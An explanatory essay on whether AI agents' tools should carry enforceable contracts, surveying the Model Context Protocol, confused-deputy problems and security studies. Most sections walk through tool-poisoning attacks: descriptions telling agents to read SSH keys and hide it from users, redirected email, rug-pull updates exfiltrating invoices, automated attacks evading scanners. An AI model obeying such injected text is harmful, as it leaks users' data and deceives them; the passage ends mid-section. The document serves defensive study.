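# Should AI agents' tools carry enforceable contracts rather than prose descriptions?

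## What does an AI agent know about the tools it calls?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, delete a file or make a payment. The host is the program that gives the model its tools and passes on its calls, such as Cursor or Claude Code.

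Many hosts find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer puts tools on a server, and any host that implements the protocol can discover and call them. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 on 14 July. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that alter something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

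The model chooses among these tools largely by reading plain-language descriptions, so whoever writes a description can steer the agent. Researchers and engineers have therefore proposed adding rules that a program checks, such as conditions on each call, permissions, and tokens that carry limited rights. Whether a rule is enforced is a separate question from whether it is the right rule. A host can apply a badly chosen rule perfectly and still let the wrong payment through, and even a good rule blocks nothing if it is only written in the prompt.

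### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The host first gets a list of tools by sending each of its servers a `tools/list` request, and the servers return a set of definitions. The host then copies the tools' names, descriptions and argument lists into the model's context, which is the text the model works from, along with the user's question.

The model now produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool, `get_weather`, and an argument, "New York". The tool has not run yet. The host parses the proposed call and sends a `tools/call` request to the server, which runs its code and returns a result of 72°F and partly cloudy. The host appends that result to the context, and the model either answers the user or proposes another call.

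The model never sees the code that runs on the server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description mentions only weather. Its code also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had harmless reasons for all of this, but neither the model nor the user could have known the tool was doing it.

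### The parts of a tool definition

Here is the weather example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, in a trimmed form and with two annotations added:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": true },
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
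    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string", "description": "City name or zip code" }
    }
  }
}
```

The tool's author writes every line of this. What differs from part to part is who uses it and whether anything tests it.

The model uses a tool's **name** to choose it, and the host uses the name to route the call. Calling a name that does not exist produces an error, which provides a limited check. But names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the host has to find its own way to tell them apart.

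The **description** is written for the model, and the protocol doesn't check it against the code. Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the servers. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code does. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. In 400 hand-labelled cases, about 96% of the mismatches the model flagged were real. Most descriptions therefore appear accurate by this method, but an agent with a few dozen tools will probably have some with wrong descriptions.

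The **schema** is a machine-readable statement of the arguments and their types. Both the model and software use it, and it is the only part that a program can test a call against. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but compliance is voluntary. Afsar started 195 servers from a random draw and found no fatal fault in any of the 2,766 schemas they offered. This suggests that developers write schemas well, but it doesn't show that servers apply them, because the study made no calls that would have tested this.

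Even a schema that the server applies checks very little. In the weather example, it checks only that `location` is present and is a string, so "New York", "Atlantis" and a paragraph of somebody's private correspondence all pass. Tool developers can write stricter schemas. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July 2026 revision allowed schemas to use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, the underlying format, and a developer could use JSON Schema to restrict an argument to a fixed list of values. But the developer of an email tool can't list the right recipients in advance, because they depend on whom each user wants to write to that day.

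The **annotations** are for the host. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with an open world of outside parties. If a hint is missing, the default is the worst case. A host might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But nothing forces a hint to be true. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write in a post that a server can claim to be read-only and delete your files anyway, and that hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The people who write the standard disagree about how much weight hints deserve.

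In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of the tools had no hints. Servers generally annotated all of their tools (72 servers) or none (122). The sample covers only servers from one package system that run on the user's own machine, and fewer than half of the 400 drawn started, so the figure may not apply to hosted servers.

### Prompt injection, and two numbers for measuring it

When the model chooses a tool, its context holds the user's request, descriptions from several third-party servers and the results of earlier calls, all as text. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar event, an attack called prompt injection. In one demonstration they describe, the attacker needed only the description field of a calendar event, because the agent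 had both a calendar tool and a tool that ran code on the user's machine.

Prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata is called tool poisoning. It reaches the model as soon as the host loads the tool list, before the agent has called any tool.

Researchers score defences on attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. They need both measures because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete any task that requires a tool.

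*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a test of tool poisoning, calculates its attack success rate by dividing successes by the number of valid outputs, which excludes garbled replies. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, 20 replies are garbled and 40 attacks work, the rate is 50% by this method and 40% if all attempts are counted. It also counts an attack as a failure when the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, because the attack being tested works through a legitimate tool. These choices are defensible, but rates from different papers should not be compared without checking their denominators.

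### What it takes to enforce a rule

A developer can use the prompt to tell an agent never to send email outside the company. The model may well comply, but if it does not, or if injected text overrides the instruction, nothing else blocks the email.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, measured how often developers leave a constraint as only a request to the model. They examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 places where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. Language models did most of the reading, and three of the researchers checked the work, in full or by sample. The team then sorted the constraints around each call by how strongly the program enforces them. Some are only requests to the model. Others are checked by code that rejects or repairs bad values. A few cannot be broken because the program never gives the model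 the tool it would need to break them.

Of the constraints on the request itself, 67% were stated to the model but not enforced by code. Some can't be enforced, since no program can verify that a model reasoned carefully. But 268 of them, across 27 of the 40 systems, concerned only form, which code could have checked. For example, TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but then checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

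Enforcing a rule on tool calls requires a monitor, a program outside the model that receives every proposed call, can refuse it, and cannot be altered by anything the model reads. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described this idea in reporting the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked about computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel assumed a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine and could run any program on it. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

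Anderson found that the commercial systems of the day did not meet this standard. One Honeywell machine checked users' memory references in hardware, but turned the check off while most of its operating system ran. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test fully.

The Air Force's problem carries over to agents with little change. An agent acts with its user's rights, and the hostile programmer is now whoever wrote the last web page it read. The old failures have carried over too, as Weng and colleagues found:

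- In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, a policy engine examines a forbidden click and denies it. The code that performs the click never reads the decision.
- SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply, but applies the limit in only one of the formats a reply can take.
- Gemini CLI has an optional enforcer that asks a language model whether a proposed call complies with a security policy. If the answer is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the call goes ahead. Five of the six paths through the code end in approval.

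Another weakness in the Gemini CLI case is that the judge is itself a model, and an attacker who influences the proposed call also influences part of what the judge reads.

A person can serve as the monitor, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to deny a call. But people see little of what an agent does. Weng and colleagues found that 48% of model outputs steered the program or ran as code, and that 73% of those never reached a person.

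A reference monitor compares requests with a list that somebody else has drawn up, so it can't show whether the rules on that list are the right ones. Weng and colleagues also tried to measure this. They gave a model a description of each call's job, but not the code, and had it work out which constraints the job needed. Code checked both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% of the sites met every constraint on the list. I would not rely on the 5.3% alone, because other analysts would draw up somewhat different lists, and a site that misses one item in four counts the same as a site that misses all of them. It is harder to explain in these ways why the median site met only a third of its list.

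Most of these gaps are harmless. The researchers judged that 114 of the 1,697 could lead to real damage, through 60 distinct flaws, and they triggered 38 of those flaws. Small patches that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases. Some risk remained in 15 of them, sometimes because applying the right rule required judging meaning, which simple pattern matching can't do.

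### Three things called contracts

Proposals to put contracts on tools use the word for at least three different things.

In one sense, a contract is a promise about what a tool does. Shi and colleagues use this sense when they call a tool's prose description its "semantic contract", which covers what the tool is for, when to use it and what side effects to expect. The protocol does not enforce this contract, and about one in ten tools in their sample did not match their descriptions.

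Another is a condition on how the tool may be called. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that skips any tool whose precondition does not hold in the current state. Once a tool has run, the system tests the result against a postcondition and updates its record of the state only if the result passes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the precondition a compact definition. Let D<sub>T</sub>(i, s, s′) mean that tool T, given input i, can take the world from state s to state s′. Adding a precondition Pre produces a new tool with

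D<sub>T|Pre</sub>(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D<sub>T</sub>(i, s, s′)

The new tool has the same code but none of the runs that would start with Pre false. The definition relies on something testing Pre before the code runs, and the monitor does this.

Some systems put promises and conditions in one record. In *Contract2Tool* (2026), a generator predicts what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A tool that updates a calendar might require an event identifier, produce an updated event and get a "high" risk label. Software can use such a record to filter tools, but the record is a prediction and can be wrong in the same ways as the description.

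The remaining sense is a grant of rights for one task, such as permission to send one message to a particular address before noon. A grant is specific to the user and the task, so the same tool would come with different grants on different days. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no direct equivalent. The closest feature on its tools page is that a server may list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, but credentials usually outlast a single task. Grants matter because an email tool can work exactly as described, on a call that meets every condition, and still send a message that nobody authorised.

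"Capability" is more ambiguous than "contract". In most writing about AI, it means something a model can do. When Weng and colleagues call a constraint "capability-bound", they mean that the model has no access to the tool it would need to violate the constraint. The word has two meanings on one page of the Model Context Protocol. A server declares a "tools capability", meaning that it supports tools. The other use is in a warning about the identifiers that servers issue for things like shopping baskets: "a handle is a name, not a capability". Here the word has its meaning from operating-system security, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. A basket number only names the basket, so a server with user accounts has to check on every call that the caller may use it. From here on, "capability" has only the operating-system meaning.

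## How do attackers use tool descriptions against agents?

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025, introduced the term "tool poisoning". It reports two experiments on Cursor, a popular coding host, and much of the later research builds on them.

### Two experiments on Cursor

In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool called `add`, which took two numbers and a piece of text called `sidenote`. According to its description, the tool would not work unless the agent first read two files on the user's machine and put their contents in `sidenote`. The files were Cursor's settings file, which typically holds credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote computers. The description also contained instructions to talk about the mathematics of addition and not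 mention the files, on the grounds that mentioning them might upset the user.

The agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and even its expanded view left out the key. Anyone who clicked "yes" thought they were approving an addition. The call also satisfied the tool's schema, which accepted any string, including a private key.

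For the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered another bogus `add` tool. This time the description of `add` was about the email tool. It claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons, and that the system would work out the real recipient later. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

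The agent didn't have to call `add` for the attack to work. Invariant Labs calls the technique shadowing. Because all the descriptions share one context, text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. The log contained an ordinary call to a trusted tool, and the only trace of the attack was the address in its arguments. A rule that let the agent use only trusted tools would have allowed that call.

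### Changing a description after approval

Some hosts ask the user to approve a server's tools when installing it. In an attack called a rug pull, the server later sends a different description, and the model reads the new one. Developers have done the same with ordinary software, uploading a harmless package to an index and adding harmful code later. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts pin each tool definition by storing a hash of it and checking for changes.

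In June 2026 Microsoft published a scenario that sets a rug pull in a finance department. The department has built an agent to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use a database of approved suppliers, an email connector and an outside server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service has reviewed the outside server and approved it, but nobody has done a separate security review. The attack then has four steps:

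1. A developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and its summary for users stay the same, but its description now contains an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to each call. The stated reason is fraud detection.
2. The agent picks up the new description automatically. Nothing in the set-up asks anyone to approve the change.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details.
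4. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer.

This pattern is illustrative. Microsoft writes that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but it names no victims and gives no count.

Every action in the scenario was permitted. The database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the call went to a server on the approved list. The department's software enforced its rules correctly, but those rules restricted only which servers the agent could call, not what it could send them. A stricter schema would not have helped much, because the attacker also controls the schema and could add the extra argument in the same update.

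### How often the attacks work

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox to measure how common the weakness is, which two demonstrations on one host can't show. It uses 353 tools from 45 real servers. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 helped draft the poisoned tools, and people then checked that each attack was possible with its server's legitimate tools. In each test, the model receives the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request, and the researchers record the calls it proposes.

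They used three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Example | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do | A clock tool whose description requires the agent to read an SSH key first | 224 | 36.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the agent makes an extra call | A "security check" whose description requires the agent to read the key before any file operation | 548 | 26.7% |
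| The user asks for something else, and the agent changes an argument | A description that redirects outgoing email | 725 | 46.7% |

The last kind, Invariant's shadowing attack, worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder for a model to detect because the agent makes the call the user wanted, with only one wrong value.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, 5.1%. Models almost never refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text and continued with the request. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which is still unsafe.

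The abstract of MCPTox gives 1,348 cases, but its table of attack types adds up to 1,497, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Later papers also disagree on the number, with *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) using 1,497 and *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) giving 1,312. MCPTox reports its results as percentages, so it is unclear which total they are based on.

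Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They have good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8b's rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the other Qwen3 models' rates also rose. Their evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion one was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

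The researchers took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, the attacks worked 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. This is probably because a tool's result is the last thing the model has read, while a description is one of many it read at the start. To have any effect, a poisoned description needs to include instructions on when to act and a plausible reason for acting. This comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that a defence can do well on the older benchmarks and still fail against poisoned descriptions.

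Adding an "IMPORTANT" tag to the attack, as Invariant had done, raised the average success rate by 2 percentage points. But on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag cut the success rate of attacks that changed arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%, possibly because it looked suspicious.

Other tests have found lower rates. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tested poisoned descriptions on four older OpenAI models and counted an attack as successful only when the record of calls showed real harm, such as a confidential document reaching the attacker. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of runs. On the same models, the rate was 34.5% for malicious servers that attacked through their tools' behaviour or results, and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images.

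### Attacks written by machine

People wrote or edited the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox by hand. Li and colleagues automated the writing for the attack in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. One language model drafts a description, a second judges whether it looks malicious, and a third acts as the agent under attack. The first model then uses the results to revise its draft, for up to three rounds.

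The paper's headline result is that the attack success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, rose from 48.2% with handmade attacks to 84.2%. The 48.2% starting point is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues had reported a base rate of 1.2% for that model on the same kind of attack. The two papers share authors, and their figures for the other models they both tested are within about 11 points of each other. DeepSeek-V3, whose rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4%, is a better guide. The rate rose by more than 10 points in eight of the twelve model settings but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

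An attacker may only want the agent to pick his tool instead of a competitor's. Agents with large tool libraries usually choose in two stages. A search program finds the descriptions most similar to the user's request, and then the model picks a tool from that shortlist. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that targets both stages. It writes a tool description in two parts. The first resembles likely user requests, so that the tool reaches the shortlist, and the second gets the model to select it.

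An attacker can practise on substitutes, without seeing the victim's tool library, search program or model, or the user's exact words. With Llama 3.3 70B as the practice model, GPT-4o selected the malicious tool 96.43% of the time in one benchmark. The agent may not have to do anything that looks harmful. For example, the user asks for the weather and the agent calls a weather tool. Any harm comes from what that tool does with the data it receives.

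### Results on models from 2026

All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models and found that some had improved a great deal and others had not.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Other companies' scripts on the page, such as an advertiser's, can add tools too. The researchers added a tool and wrote in its description that the agent must always call it before a legitimate step such as sending an email. The older GPT-4o called it and leaked data in 72% of runs, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 78%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers buried the instruction in a 1,203-word description full of compliance jargon, the attack never worked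 on Opus 4.6 but worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72% of runs.

The same researchers tested whether the model also reacts to annotations, which are meant for the host. The model called a tool named `audit_logger`, which had a neutral description and a read-only hint, in 87% of runs on average. The hint's contribution is unclear because they did not report results for that name without the hint, and names alone have an effect. In a broader test with a different tool, the hint produced calls in only 6% of runs. Hints may sometimes add to an attack, but the size of the effect is unknown.

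Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, compared nine models while keeping the host and the tools the same. Two of their 25 attacks work mainly through descriptions. In one, the description redirects or changes the arguments that the user wanted. In the other, it makes the agent carry out unnecessary calls first. Each figure below comes from 15 trials:

| Model | Changed arguments | Unnecessary calls |
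|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 100% | 80% |

The unnecessary calls never worked on the study's two smallest models, which have 3 billion parameters each. These models may be too weak to carry out the extra steps, and they did badly on many of the other attacks.

In this study, "tool shadowing" means that a malicious server registers a tool that covers up a legitimate one. Invariant's email attack is much closer to the "changed arguments" column, so the study's average of only 0.7% for tool shadowing doesn't show that developers have solved the problem Invariant found.

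A model's developer can therefore reduce the risk, and Anthropic's recent models resist one form of the attack well. But the best model in the table still made unnecessary calls in 40% of trials, and switching models alone may raise the other attack's success rate from 0% to 100%.

### Does scanning descriptions help?

One defence is to scan tool descriptions before the model reads them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* cites an earlier study that scanned 83 randomly chosen servers and reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. This figure is only a rough indication of how common the problem is, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of servers and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that anyone meant harm.

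Scanners also miss many attacks. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran two popular scanners on them. Invariant's mcp-scan looks for suspicious patterns and data flows, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to inspect the server. Each caught four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard was much better at finding malicious code, but each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Invariant's scanner has to start the server first, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan.

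An attacker can also practise against the scanner, as Li and colleagues did. With o1-mini as the judge, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handmade attacks and only 1.0% of the automated ones. A second detector did better, but its rate still fell from 77.4% for handmade attacks to 31.4% for automated ones. AI-Infra-Guard had the lowest rate in the paper, 0.3%, when a smaller model was the judge. Detection improved with a stronger judge, so scanning may get better as models do, though at a higher price.

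Birhan and colleagues tested a scanner that reads both tool descriptions and tool results. Across eight attacks and four models, it cut the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 53.8%. It did little against attacks that change a tool call's arguments, where the average fell from 55% to 50%, or against attacks that cause unnecessary calls, where it stayed at 75%. The averages for these two kinds of attack come from only 20 trials each, so the five-point drop could easily be chance.

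Scanners struggle here because legitimate descriptions are full of instructions too. A payment tool may say that the agent must call `get_quote` first, and an attacker's tool can use nearly the same sentence. A scanner strict enough to catch the attacker's tool will also flag the legitimate one. Hao and Tan's checker for risky server designs had this problem. It caught all 12 of the problems it was looking for but also raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without one. A version that looked only at schemas found nothing, because a schema doesn't show which of its text fields are dangerous.

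### Does it help to show descriptions to users?

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full description and mark the parts that only the model would normally see. This would improve on a dialog that hides the SSH key. But by November 2025, little had changed in Cursor. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a rerun of the `add` attack on seven hosts. Cursor's agent read both files and passed on their contents, while the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the attack, and Cline explained to the user why it looked like an attempt to steal data. Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow gave partial protection.

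Even a host that displays everything relies on people to read it. An agent may have dozens of tools, and a rug pull means that reading each description once is not enough. Users also can't count on noticing an attack, because the agent usually finishes the job they gave it. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark that ran agents through Cline, attacks that tried to execute commands succeeded against GPT-4o 98% of the time, and the agent still completed 99% of users' requests. Under the description attacks on WebMCP, agents completed 81% of tasks. Lee and colleagues did not test whether real users would spot the attack, but users would probably have little reason to look for one.

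### Can training make models resist?

In the seven-host test, the three hosts that blocked the `add` attack were all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* attributes this to the model's refusals. This is a clear improvement on the refusal rates in MCPTox. But Claude Code, running the same model, only partly stopped the attack. Cline did well against `add` but followed another poisoned description's instruction to run a remote script. The paper gives only one result for each host and attack, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

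The host's system prompt, the standing text it puts before the user's request, also affects whether an attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that a poisoned description worked every time on GPT-4o in a host with a very short system prompt. When they swapped in Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell to 6.7%. That prompt did not protect every model, though. In Cursor itself, the same attack succeeded every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and 93.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

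Training a model to ignore injected instructions has not solved the problem either. Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to treat outside text as data. Both failed, and one version of the attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ. A detector that looks for unnatural-sounding text missed 85.71% of the descriptions written by a language model, because they read like normal English. Defending against these attacks is difficult because a tool's description is supposed to influence which tool the model picks, and a model that ignored descriptions completely could not use tools it had never seen before.

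### Stopping the data instead

Lee and colleagues also tried a defence that does not change the model. A separate program intercepted every call to a third-party tool and limited which arguments the tool could receive. In most attempts the agent still followed the poisoned description and called the attacker's tool, but no data reached the attacker in any run, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Another rule tied each tool name to the source that first registered it. This also reduced the success rate to zero for attacks that replaced a legitimate tool with one of the same name.

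These results come from four tasks, and the researchers enforced the rules in their own test program instead of a real browser. They also knew which tools came from third parties and what each task required. In Microsoft's scenario, the outside server legitimately needs bank details, so a ban on sending it financial data would stop the theft but also break the service. Microsoft recommends inspecting the arguments of outgoing calls for sensitive data and asking a person to approve the riskiest calls. Either measure works only if someone has decided in advance that the server may receive a supplier's bank details but not a summary of thirty unpaid invoices.

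## What is a confused deputy, and why do agents become one?

In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the thief had no access to the company's database, but he got the agent to use its own access for him. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler, which is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. The events happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

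### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

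The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the caller as the compiler, which had the right to write to BILL, so checking the caller's identity did not help. Hardy explains that the compiler's rights came from two sources. It was supposed to use its licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file did not specify which right the compiler was using. Checking only the user's rights would have protected BILL, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing to STAT, which had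 to be protected from users too.

Adding a check to the compiler would not have worked well either. Banning writes to other directories would have blocked a useful feature, and banning writes to SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it. Banning writes to BILL would have protected only one sensitive file, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became unsafe when Tymshare added the licence. Nobody could have seen this without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

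Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of rights to use. The compiler could now open the debugging file with the user's rights, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of rights, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, which would let the user hand over the file together with the right to write to it.

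### Ambient authority

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro define in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to doors that have no keys and open only for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by passing the file's name and no credentials, and the request succeeds if the program's account has permission.

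A program that can't tell which right it is using can't reserve that right for a particular purpose. Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority is not enough. A program with a separate key for each door might still try all its keys until one worked, and an attacker could then trick it just as easily. The program also has to use each key only for its intended purpose, which is difficult for a language model.

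### The agent as deputy

Suppose an agent can read a user's email, open the user's files and make payments. It typically gets these rights when the user connects the accounts, and can use any of them on any later call. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, so the agent reads messages from strangers. If one of those messages contains an instruction to pay an invoice and the model proposes the payment, the call goes out with valid credentials. The payment service receives the same request as it would if the user had wanted to pay.

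*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical attack of this kind on a system with several agents. The user asks the main agent only to summarise invoices. The main agent reads a stranger's email requesting a payment and hands the job to a finance agent, without passing on that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential and pays. The payment service can identify its caller, but it can't detect that the request originated in the email.

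The reviewers list three differences between AI agents and Hardy's compiler. The model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Rights are spread across users, companies, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, while Hardy's user gave the file name to the compiler directly.

### Instagram's password resets

One large incident in 2026 closely resembled Hardy's original case. Meta had an AI support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. On 31 May, Meta discovered that strangers were using the tool to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which hackers released on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent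 a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password. Attackers briefly defaced accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

Meta writes in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "functioned as intended". The bug was in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta noticed. The number of stolen accounts may be lower. Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some resets may have come from the real owners. Attackers could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication.

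As in Hardy's case, the attacker had no right to the account, the tool could reset anybody's password, and the attacker supplied the one value that determined who benefited. He didn't need a clever prompt, and a web form with the same missing check would have had the same vulnerability. The missing check therefore explains the incident better than the use of a language model does.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that the AI mattered because it replaced a person. A support worker might have found it odd that a stranger wanted to redirect a celebrity's recovery email, and companies have long relied on such judgement without writing it into code. This is plausible, but a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security points out that attackers trick human support staff too, and neither article compares how often people and AI are fooled.

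Stack Overflow's article proposes a line of code that changes the recovery address only if the person has signed in as the account's owner. That would have stopped the attack, but the tool was built for people who are locked out and can't sign in. Meta plans to check the address against the account's existing information before starting any reset. This rule suits the tool better, though it doesn't help people who have also lost access to their old email.

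### Consent given once and used twice

The standard's own security guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, applies the term "confused deputy" to an attack that involves no language model at all. Some MCP servers are proxies, which pass requests on to another company's service. The user grants the proxy access through OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use an account on another. The proxy identifies itself to the service with the same fixed ID, whichever program is connecting through it. The attack goes like this:

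1. The user connects through the proxy and consents. The service leaves a cookie in the user's browser, recording that the user has approved the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers a program of his own with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new connection for it.
3. The user clicks. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. An authorisation code goes to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now use the service as that user.

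The service identified both the browser and the proxy correctly. But the user had consented to one program's access, and the proxy let another program use that consent. The guidance therefore requires proxies to record which programs each user has approved, and to ask the user about any new one before contacting the service. The guidance doesn't name any victims of the attack. The attack also depends on programs being able to register themselves automatically. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated that feature, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

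### A bug report that opened private projects

Checking whose rights a request should use could fix Meta's and the proxies' problems, but it would not have stopped the attack described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

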